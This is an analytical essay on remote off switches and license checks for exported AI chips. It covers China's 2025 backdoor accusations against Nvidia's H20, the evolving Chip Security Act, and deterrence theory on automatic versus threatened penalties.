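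The Center also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Only one commercial phone ever used it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access. Clipper is therefore a better precedent for owners escaping a control than for attackers abusing one, although the Center presents it as a case of outsiders gaining access through a backdoor.

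The danger to hospitals would come mostly through cloud services, since the proposals cover only data-center chips. A hospital's rented X-ray-reading software might run in a data center that also trains commercial AI models. If the chips there stopped, doctors could read the images themselves, but more slowly. The danger would be greater for a hospital that relied on AI to monitor patients overnight. The cloud company could move urgent work to another data center, unless the same lost key or false update had stopped the chips there too.

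The safest backup would be a reserve of chips that need no license or that use a separate key. Even a few thousand could keep the most urgent services running. But smugglers want chips that need no license, so the authority would have to guard and count them by older methods, such as seals and regular inspections.

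## China's objections to the H20 and the US response

Buyers may refuse a chip they suspect a foreign government could switch off, even if it has no off switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways around a device's normal security) in the H20, an AI chip for Chinese customers. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, but the dispute shows how hard it would be to sell a chip with a real off switch to the country the switch is meant to restrain.

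### From an export ban to a summons

Nvidia developed the H20 after the US restricted exports of more advanced AI chips in late 2023. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, Reuters reported. Senior Democratic senators objected that such chips would give China capabilities that its own chips could not (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

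Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying the H20 was no longer advanced and suggesting that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Their remarks annoyed many people in China, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that skepticism about the H20 rose sharply there afterward.

On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and remotely control devices. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed exploring location checks on advanced AI chips.

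The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on July 31. Its statement, as translated by Geopolitechs, cited "serious security issues" with Nvidia's chips and said American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

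The CAC cited three Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Each lets officials summon a company over a significant security risk and require it to fix the problem. Geopolitechs says that a summons is not normally a penalty, and that any fine for a company would likely be no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to Nvidia. The CAC had opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on March 31, 2023, and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its last full financial year, or 13% of its total sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

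Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, still called for "convincing security proofs".

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

On August 5, Nvidia repeated its denial and argued that chips should never have kill switches. It said that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system, and that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia also argued that kill switches would make foreign customers distrust American technology. It compared buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

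Nvidia accepts some forms of remote control, such as software that wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. An off switch meant for enforcement can't meet that condition, since a switch that owners controlled would not restrain owners who broke the rules.

The objection is strongest against a secret switch or one that depends on a single key. Buyers would know about an openly documented license check, and several parties could share the power to sign licenses. Nvidia already slows down customers' virtual machines when their software licenses lapse. But Nvidia is right that customers who never broke a rule would still face the risk of a mass shutdown.

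### Three ways to build the alleged switch

On August 10, 2025, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published the most detailed version of the accusation, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips*, which describes three ways to disable an H20.

The simplest switch is a timer in the circuits that manage the chip's power. After the chip had run for a set time, or when its temperature or voltage reached a set value, the circuit would cut the power or change the voltage to a level that made the chip malfunction. In the article's example, chips sold to China stop after 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use. The owner could not block the switch, because it needs no outside signal. But it would be a poor sanction, because a timer set at the factory would disable chips whether or not their owners complied.

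The second method changes the program that starts the chip so that the program first checks the chip's location or authorization. If the check fails, the chip could refuse to start, lose some features or run more slowly. This is close to the firmware licensing that Petrie proposed in 2024. Yuyuan Tantian points out that almost all H20s go to China, so a switch in that model would hardly affect anyone else.

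The third uses updates to Nvidia's CUDA software to activate a backdoor. An owner could avoid this by refusing updates, but would then miss new features. Yuyuan Tantian argues that this is a hard choice because more than four million developers use CUDA.

All three methods are technically plausible. An expert at Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, told Yuyuan Tantian that adding a disabling circuit during production would be relatively easy, though expensive. But the article describes what Nvidia could do and reports no test of an actual H20.

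### The bill and the experts behind the accusation

The CAC did not name the American lawmakers or experts it had in mind. The lawmakers were probably the sponsors of the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 8, 2025, and eight members of the House introduced their version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

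The main expert is most likely Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and whom Yuyuan Tantian names. On May 5, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and stop them from starting up if they lacked a proper export license. He said that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts agreed with him about tracking.

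Reuters described preventing unlicensed chips from starting as more complex than checking their location, and Foster said only that it was time to begin discussing it. The CAC seems to have applied the experts' confidence about tracking to remote shutdown as well. Yuyuan Tantian made the same mistake and also wrote that Foster's bill would require backdoors, although the bill as introduced required only location checks.

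Yuyuan Tantian's better argument draws on the 2024 CNAS report on governing AI chips, which found that many of the necessary features were already common on advanced chips. Secure boot and attestation would help Nvidia build a license check, but a chip with both still runs without a license unless someone adds the check. Foster would also have had little reason to propose a license check if Nvidia's chips were already known to have one.

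### Why Nvidia could not prove its denial

The official English version of the accusation is more cautious than Geopolitechs' translation. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) refers to "alleged" risks, while in the translation, Nvidia's chips had been "exposed" as insecure. Neither version identifies a faulty circuit, a suspicious signal or a chip that had shut down. The independent experts in Reuters' report discussed whether tracking was feasible, so their comments don't support the claim that the H20 had a hidden switch.

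Nvidia could not disprove the accusation with any number of working chips, though one chip shutting down on command would prove it. A month of testing would reveal a shutdown timer set for 500 hours but not one set for five years. If the trigger were a secret 128-bit code, trying every possible code at a rate of a billion per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

Inspecting the chip's design would work better than testing the chip from outside, but Nvidia would have to show inspectors its most confidential files. The inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory had built the chip from those files. Even if they found no remote off switch, Nvidia could add one later, because it can sign new firmware at any time.

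Nvidia had a strong commercial reason not to hide a kill switch in the H20, since it could have lost most of its Chinese business if anyone had found it. This makes Nvidia's denial more believable but does not prove it, because a government might have pressed the company to cooperate or tampered with the chips without its knowledge. A hidden switch was possible, but nobody in this exchange gave a good reason to think there was one.

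### What Beijing wanted

The CAC may have been sincerely worried about security. American officials were planning to put location checks on exported chips, and Geopolitechs considers these plans the CAC's main reason for acting. Chinese officials could also worry about depending on chips whose firmware an American company controls, even if they did not believe that the switch already existed.

The summons was also a useful bargaining tool. It came during trade talks, about two weeks after the US reversed its ban, and left Beijing free to drop the matter or begin a formal review. Geopolitechs wrote at the time that Nvidia still had a decent chance of convincing the CAC because US-China relations were improving.

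A third possible motive was to help Chinese chipmakers. Yuyuan Tantian devoted much of its article to issues unrelated to backdoors. It complained that the H20 has only about 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and performs 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5 trillion. It also quoted the Qianxin expert on the need for other countries to develop their own hardware and software.

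These motives are compatible, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most. The complaints about speed and energy suggest that China would have objected to the H20 even if a security audit had found no problems.

Nvidia sold few H20s in the following months. It reported only about $50 million in revenue from them in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government was still allowing H200 sales case by case a year later, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

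Chinese demand for Nvidia's best chips evidently continued despite the dispute. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The original version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have allowed the Commerce Department to order exporters to include an off switch in AI chips without further approval from Congress. The bill would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the department to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to mandate any it judged appropriate.

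The bill also required the department to consider whether each method would slow the chips or create new vulnerabilities, and to estimate what it would cost an owner to defeat the method on a large scale. Critics still saw the study as a step toward disabling chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets the clause as covering both reduced performance and a kill switch.

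Later drafts moved away from this idea. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and left performance limits until after a feasibility study. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is dated July 15, before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so China's complaint did not start the redrafting.

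By March 2026 the bill barred the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, though accounts differ on whether there was also a recorded vote.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a similar text in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the original in several ways:

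| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first security mechanisms | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years, with annual updates for three more |
| Ways to change how illegally acquired chips work | Commerce must study them | Not on the list of subjects to study |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
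| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require one |

The amendment also states that it does not involve geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. It would not require chipmakers to change their hardware to verify location or apply to chips in the United States.

The amendment says that nobody may interpret it as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. Supporters overstate this protection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but chipmakers could still add one voluntarily. The amendment is also meant to preserve the department's other powers over exports. A future administration might try to use those powers to make a switch a condition of sale, although it would have to explain why Congress had specified that the amendment did not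 call for one.

The bill would help the government find smuggled chips but would not disable them. One permitted method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. If the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometers of the server, because nothing travels faster than light. Other options include inspections and certifications by American companies. If a check failed, the amendment would allow the government to require a report to the Commerce Department, and the chip would keep running while officials decided what to do.

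### The defense bill in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but it had a good chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. In July, Beijing had denounced a plan to add three measures against China to the bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports.

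Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, removing the last important obstacle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first public sign of support. Faisal reports that Scott approved adding three export bills and that congressional leaders had already agreed. In November, Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act as one of three candidates for inclusion. Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, but it is not yet known whether the final text will keep the disclaimer about kill switches.

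Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the bill's March text that it might not require stronger mechanisms until about four years after it passes. If Congress passed the bill with the same deadlines in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be due until the end of 2030.

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, and government audits use its records. The software was optional when Nvidia defended it in 2025.

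Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of Foster's original plan closest to the CAC's accusation.

### A penalty the buyer must first accept

An off switch in an exported chip can restrain a Chinese company only if the company gets the chip, and Beijing can discourage or forbid the purchase. How much China loses by refusing a chip depends on the alternatives. It lost relatively little by refusing the H20 because the H20 was weak. It would lose more by refusing a much faster chip, but Washington is least willing to sell faster chips.

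A Chinese company may want a chip that Washington can disable, even if its own government objects. Suppose a foreign chip does three times as much work as the best Chinese chip, but there is a 20% chance at the start of each year that Washington will permanently stop renewing its license. Over five years, the foreign chip would work for an average of 2.7 years and do as much as the Chinese chip would in eight, so the company would gain by buying it. The government might still object because Washington could disable every company's chips at once, perhaps during a war.

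The US could offer better chips to buyers who accept a remote off switch. The CNAS report suggests looser export restrictions for low-risk Chinese customers as one incentive for on-chip controls. Yuyuan Tantian used this proposal to argue against the H20. If the US rewards such controls with export approval, its approval of the H20 raises the suspicion that the chip contains hidden ones. Offering this incentive could therefore make buyers more suspicious that chips have undisclosed off switches.

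China's refusal would not protect the users of smuggled chips. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If chips sold in other countries contained a license check, smuggled ones would too. Most of the buyers who had to accept the switch would then be honest data-center owners in third countries, who would risk a shutdown so that the US could catch the users of smuggled chips.

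CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would help such buyers, because the US could safely export more chips to countries where smuggling is a concern. That argument is weaker for an off switch, which could disable the buyer's own chips. The June amendment's requirements are milder than an off switch, but it would still let the Commerce Department waive them if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

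### Whether an open design would help

An open design could address much of the complaint about hidden switches. Nvidia could publish the firmware and circuits that check licenses, and engineers from both countries could inspect them. The engineers would also need access to the power management circuits, where Yuyuan Tantian suggests the timer could be placed, and would have to check finished chips against the design, as Petrie's auditors would. Both countries would have to approve every firmware update, because an update could add a hidden switch after the audit.

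Nvidia would probably resist opening the rest of the chip, which contains trade secrets. If it published only the security features, a switch could still be hidden among the billions of other transistors. Inspectors might instead study the complete design in a secure room without taking copies, which would protect some secrets but make it harder for outside experts to check their conclusions.

Joint inspection would also help anyone trying to defeat the switch. Chinese engineers looking for a hidden backdoor would learn exactly where the license checks are, and Chinese owners are the ones the US most wants to restrain. The license signatures would remain secure because they depend on a secret key, but sensors and tamper circuits may be easier to avoid once an attacker knows where they are.

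Even a fully documented chip would give the US the power China fears if the chip stopped working whenever the US withheld a license. An audit therefore cannot settle who should hold the signing key, and the US has little reason to share control of the key when it is enforcing its own export controls.

An open design would work better under a treaty, because both countries would accept limits and each could build the same published mechanism into its own chips. China could keep developing its own chip industry, and neither side would have to trust a finished chip from the other. The two countries would still need to inspect each other's factories and agree on who could refuse a license.

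## Whether an automatic penalty is more believable than a threatened one

A government that has threatened to punish a violation may change its mind when the time comes, because punishing would also hurt its own companies or allies. Washington's resolve on chip exports has wavered before, as when it reversed its ban on H20 sales within three months in 2025. Owners who expect this have less reason to obey. Advocates of automatic penalties want to remove that doubt, and assuming that the sensors and license checks work, a simple formula shows how much this would help:

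expected penalty = *p* × *q* × *S*

*p* is the chance of detecting the violation, *q* is the chance that punishment follows detection, and *S* is the size of the loss. Automation is meant to raise *q* toward one.

Suppose an owner could gain $200 million by tampering with 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. If the owner would lose only the chips, *S* is $300 million. If there is an 80% chance of detection and a 25% chance that detection leads to punishment, the expected penalty is $60 million, so tampering pays. If detection always leads to punishment, the expected penalty rises to $240 million and tampering no longer pays.

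### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that debates about arms control focused too much on detecting violations and too little on what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the consequences outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes a warning from Iklé's January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". It is harder for a violator to discourage an automatic penalty than a threatened one, but no harder to absorb it.

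Iklé expected political obstacles to punishment. The injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over something already done, and world opinion would not help much because people soon forget. Roberts adds that states often ignore cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Other governments dispute the evidence, and Roberts suspects they sometimes find this more convenient than acting on it. A chip that reacts to its own sensors can act without a coalition or evidence that other governments accept.

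Threatened penalties sometimes work. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci considered sanctions instrumental in North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. Governments can also threaten far more than the loss of some chips. If sanctions would cost a violator $10 billion, but governments have only a 10% chance of imposing them after detection, the expected penalty at the same 80% detection rate is $800 million, more than three times the automatic penalty in the example above.

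Iklé also distinguished measures that only restore the earlier military balance from measures that leave the violator worse off. He argued that merely restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, because a cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if caught.

A chip that destroys itself when tampered with is a somewhat harsher penalty, since the owner also loses the chip's legal uses. But an owner of 100,000 chips who tampers with 100 risks only 0.1% of them. Stopping all 100,000 would be a much harsher punishment, but somebody would have to decide to refuse the licenses.

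### Giving up the choice in advance

Iklé proposed that the injured country show it would accept sacrifices, including higher military spending and the risk of an arms race. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a different remedy, which is to give up the freedom to back down.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

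A state doesn't need to bind itself to a threat it would want to carry out anyway, such as a threat to fight back if attacked. Binding matters when carrying out the threat would hurt the state that made it too. A treaty on AI could involve both kinds of threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an agreement in which chips only report what their owners do with them. If one state cheats, the others retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits as well. That threat is believable without an off switch, because a state whose rival has started racing would probably want to race too. But few states would abandon a whole treaty over 50 altered chips, and an automatic penalty is most useful for small violations like this.

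Schelling's everyday examples resemble a tamper response. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, and banks put time locks on their vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the lock, just as a powerful chip owner gains nothing by threatening a regulator who cannot call off the tamper response.

The owner has to know about the commitment and believe it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that an adversary tends to expect "one more chance", whatever a government says. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks into Berlin. Schelling accepted that such outbursts could intimidate people but did not want the United States to depend on them.

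An automatic penalty can be more believable than a threatened one because people can test the chips that would carry it out. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, including checking whether they disable themselves when someone tampers with them. For a million chips at $30,000 each, the tests would use up at most $30 million worth of chips.

Even a binding commitment may leave room for negotiation. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the bet mainly moves the bargaining to someone harder to reach. Automation moves the bargaining to an earlier date, when owners and their governments can lobby over the sensors' limits or over whether chips should have a tamper response at all. The US Congress removed the study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips from the Chip Security Act before anyone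 had built such a mechanism. Raising *q* to one therefore requires political will years before the first violation.

A possible violator could also make the commitment. Petrie and colleagues propose that owners voluntarily lock their chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so. Each side could renew its commitment well before the old one expired, so that a missed renewal would warn the others. If neither of two rivals wanted to go first, they could take turns locking a small share of their chips.

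### How much each trigger leaves to officials

Only the destruction of a tampered chip is automatic from beginning to end. The other penalties depend on officials at some point:

| Penalty | What has to happen after detection | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction after tampering | Nothing more; nobody can stop it | The chips that sensed tampering |
| Halt after tampering | Officials must resist pressure to restart the chips | Computing time on those chips |
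| License refusal | Officials must refuse, then keep refusing | Computing time on any or all of the owner's chips |
| Trade sanctions | Governments must agree on them, impose them and keep them in place | Whatever the governments choose |

Officials can refuse a license by doing nothing, whereas sanctions need a fresh agreement. But once the chips have stopped, their owner has a strong reason to press for a new license. Customers lose services, employees worry about their jobs, and an allied government may call to complain. With weekly licenses, officials face this pressure 52 times a year. If they had a 5% chance of giving in each week, they would have only a 7% chance of holding out for the whole year, or 59% if the weekly chance were 1%.

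Officials could make a refusal to renew licenses more believable by limiting their own discretion. Schelling notes that American negotiators have a firmer position when Congress has fixed their limits by law and will not meet again in time to change them. A statute could forbid the licensing authority to renew licenses for chips that are missing from their registered location. Such a law would work best for facts that an inspector can check, and would be harder to write for disputed cases, such as whether an owner deliberately misreported a training run.

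A state could also use its power to refuse as blackmail. If chips lock down unless several states approve regular updates to their rules, one state could withhold its approval to extract concessions. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the states, or even a single one, extend the current rules. If one signature were also enough to license chips, honest owners would be protected from blackmail, but refusing to sign would be almost useless as a penalty because a violator would need only one friendly signer.

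### Owners who do not fear punishment

Built-in enforcement is also meant for terrorists and powerful states, whom ordinary threats may not deter. The calculation *p* × *q* × *S* doesn't fit terrorists, who may not care about losing money or going to prison but still need working chips. Petrie and colleagues note that built-in rules have the advantage of preventing violations directly, whereas other systems have to find violators and punish them.

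In the earlier example, if the chips destroy themselves before the owner can use them illegally, a detected violation brings no gain. With an 80% chance of detection, the average gain falls from $200 million to $40 million. Even an owner who did not mind losing $300 million worth of chips would have much less reason to attempt a violation.

A powerful state can resist sanctions by threatening to retaliate, but this threat comes too late once a chip has disabled itself. The state could still retaliate against the country that designed the chip. The designers could answer that the owner had the last opportunity to avoid the loss, by leaving the chip alone. That answer would be more convincing if the owner had accepted the mechanism when buying the chip.

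Aarne and Petrie acknowledge two limits that narrow the claim considerably. If only some data centers have chips with built-in enforcement, an owner willing to break the rules openly can move the work to ordinary chips. Chips also often cannot detect misuse. For example, a program that searches for security flaws does much the same computing whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Built-in enforcement therefore works only against owners who cannot get enough chips without it, and only for violations that the hardware can detect.

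### The cost of removing judgment

Unlike a court, a tamper sensor cannot treat a careless technician differently from a spy. Punishing accidents adds little to deterrence, because the technician never chose to break a rule. Owners may train their staff better in response, but some accidents will still happen. If a chip destroys itself, its owner can appeal only after the loss.

The penalty may also be out of proportion to the offense. Destroying chips is roughly proportionate to unlicensed computing, because an owner who tampers with more chips risks losing more of them. But it is far too small a penalty for stealing an AI model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, so the automatic penalty might be the loss of a single $30,000 chip. Deterring that thief would take prosecution, sanctions or some other penalty that people have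 to impose.

Automation can also make an excessive penalty believable. Schelling argued in 1956 that a threat is too large only if its size makes people doubt it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Most drivers would doubt that a city would destroy their car for overtime parking, but they would believe it if every parking space had a machine that did so. Schelling's reasoning fails when the machine makes mistakes, because it then penalizes some people who complied.

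Schelling explains that a threat also needs a promise, because "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe that stopping will keep them safe. Suppose an owner who cheats has an 80% chance of losing its chips, but an honest owner has a 30% chance of losing them to a political dispute. Obeying the rules then reduces the risk by only 50 percentage points. A tamper response that nobody can trigger remotely has an advantage over licensing here, because a hostile government cannot use it to single out an owner.

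Permanently destroying chips leaves governments little to bargain with. Schelling distinguishes between deterring someone from acting and compelling someone to change course. The other side has no reason to give in to compulsion unless the pressure can be stopped or reversed once it complies. Governments could not offer to revive burned-out chips in exchange for an inspection. They could promise to keep licensing the owner's other chips, but the destroyed ones would give them no more leverage.

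### Halts that officials can lift

A reversible halt leaves some room for judgment and bargaining. The chip stops at once, but officials can then restart it if the cause was a cooling failure, require an inspection before restarting it, or keep it off longer for a more serious offense.

The drawback is that the penalty again depends on officials' resolve. A chip that costs $30,000 and lasts five years provides about $115 worth of computing a week, so a four-week halt of 10,000 chips would cost their owner about $4.6 million. With an 80% chance of detection, the halt would have to last more than four years to deter the owner who expected to gain $200 million, unless it also prevented the gain. Few officials could convincingly promise a halt that long.

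A milder penalty might be easier to keep in place. If chips were guaranteed a baseline level of use, officials could refuse a license without shutting down a hospital's software. The owner would lose less each week, but the refusal might last much longer.

Designers could also borrow the bank's time lock. A chip that detected tampering might stay off for at least 30 days, whatever officials said, and then accept a new license. A false trigger would therefore deprive an honest owner of the chip only temporarily. The chip would need a clock that its owner could not move forward.

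### The farm machines taken from Melitopol

A theft in Ukraine shows how remote disabling can work when somebody wants to use it. In March 2022, Russian forces captured Melitopol and took 27 farm machines from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. CNN reported the theft in May, and DW notes that CNN's account relied on an unnamed source in the occupied city. The account valued the machines at nearly $5 million, with combine harvesters worth $300,000 each.

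The thieves moved the machines about 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, in southern Russia. Farm Equipment reports that satellite positioning last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt, and that the dealership disabled them remotely. Accounts differ on how many machines were involved. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) says that only some of the equipment was disabled.

This penalty was discretionary, but the decision to impose it was easy. The machines were already gone, tracking data showed where they were, and locking them cost the dealer almost nothing. The main reason to hesitate would have been fear of reprisals against people still living in Melitopol. A regulator deciding whether to stop a large company's data centers would have a harder choice.

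The lock did not deter the theft. The soldiers may not have known about it, and a penalty can deter only people who know about it. It did keep the thieves from using the machines, although they could presumably still have sold the parts. The lock also seems to have depended on a signal reaching the machines, and a thief who expected the signal could have blocked it.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

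The Taiwanese case was only a threat, which nobody carried out. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print the patterns on the best chips, and their largest buyer is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability after American officials raised concerns about an invasion.

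The report made the threat public, which had not happened with the lock on the farm machines. But the ability it described was not automatic, so somebody would still have to decide to use it. After a full invasion that decision might be fairly easy, because fighting and the loss of foreign supplies could stop the factories anyway. During a blockade it would be much harder, because the factories might still be running and disabling them would hurt Taiwan and TSMC's customers around the world before it hurt China.

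In an automatic version, the machines could need regular approval from the Netherlands to keep running. China could not then prevent a shutdown by pressuring Dutch officials to do nothing, but damage to Taiwan's undersea cables might stop the factories by accident. The factories' owners would probably prefer to leave the decision to people, even though this makes the threat less certain.

The threat might have little effect on Beijing in either form. China has political reasons for wanting control of Taiwan that do not depend on working chip factories, so it might accept losing the machines. Continued peace would not prove that the threat had worked, either. As Schelling says of deterrence in general, a country that holds back never has to admit that a threat was the reason.

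## Whether disabling still deters once the safeguard has been defeated

A chip's automatic penalty is certain only while the parts that carry it out still work, and an owner who tampers with a chip is usually trying to break those parts. The objection has three steps:

1. A chip can disable itself only if its sensors detect an attack or its license check finds that the allowance has run out, and only if the circuit that stops the chip then works.
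2. A successful bypass, meaning any method that lets the chip run without the license check or the tamper response, removes at least one of these parts.
3. The chip therefore punishes only the attempts that fail.

Ordinary punishment does not have this weakness. A burglar who disables an alarm can still go to prison, because the police and the courts do not depend on the alarm. In the formula *p* × *q* × *S*, automation raises *q*, the chance that punishment follows detection, toward one. But a bypass lowers *p*, the chance of detection, toward zero, so the expected penalty also falls toward zero, even if punishment always follows detection.

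The first step is true by definition. The second needs qualifying because a bypass may remove only one of the two triggers, so an owner who defeats the tamper sensors may still have a chip that needs licenses. The third step is right about the chip itself, but inspectors and governments can still act from outside, and the losses from failed attempts may be enough to discourage some owners. Petrie and Aarne want bypassing the safeguards to be more expensive than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances, and they do not claim that the safeguards would withstand every attack. Whether the safeguards achieve this depends on how often attacks fail, how much they cost, and whether a method developed on one chip works on the next.

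### How different attackers compare

Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-funded private groups and states. Their prospects differ mainly in whether they could repeat a success on thousands of chips:

| Attacker | Most realistic route | Can the attacker repeat it cheaply? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding license rules | Flaws in firmware or in the license check | Yes, if the flaw is in every chip | An employee may report it |
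| Well-funded private group | Laboratory attacks on selected chips | Partly; the knowledge carries over, but each chip needs work | Equipment, skilled staff and ruined chips |
| State | Editing individual chips | No, according to Ansari | The time and cost of each chip |
| State | Compromising the design or the factory | Yes, across a whole production run | Audits and random testing |

Having to keep the secret among a few trusted employees would hinder a company but not reliably stop it. Petrie and Aarne point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

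States are the hardest case. Petrie and Aarne conclude from public research that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states can probably do it. They cannot say how much it would cost to get past the enclosure on each additional device. A state that openly broke a treaty might put thousands of experts to work on a systematic process for freeing its chips. Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor added before the chips leave the factory.

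These views differ over how much it costs to defeat the safeguard on each chip, a figure nobody has published. Petrie's embedded security blocks are meant to raise that cost. Petrie notes that the smallest features on the most advanced chips are too fine for most common circuit-editing tools. But Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few, because smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry to resist electrical eavesdropping and deliberately induced faults. Designers could probably make the blocks larger, since 10,000 blocks with three times as many transistors each would still use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

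A backdoor that freed enough chips to matter would be hard to hide from random testing. If testers examined one in 1,000 devices, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. For 10,000 compromised devices, the chance is above 99.99%. The testers would still have to recognize the backdoor.

### Safeguards that have already failed

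According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the top-rated enclosures from IBM and Private Machines. Two Cambridge researchers did break an older IBM module in 2001, but they extracted its encryption key through a software weakness, so there was nothing for the tamper sensors to detect.

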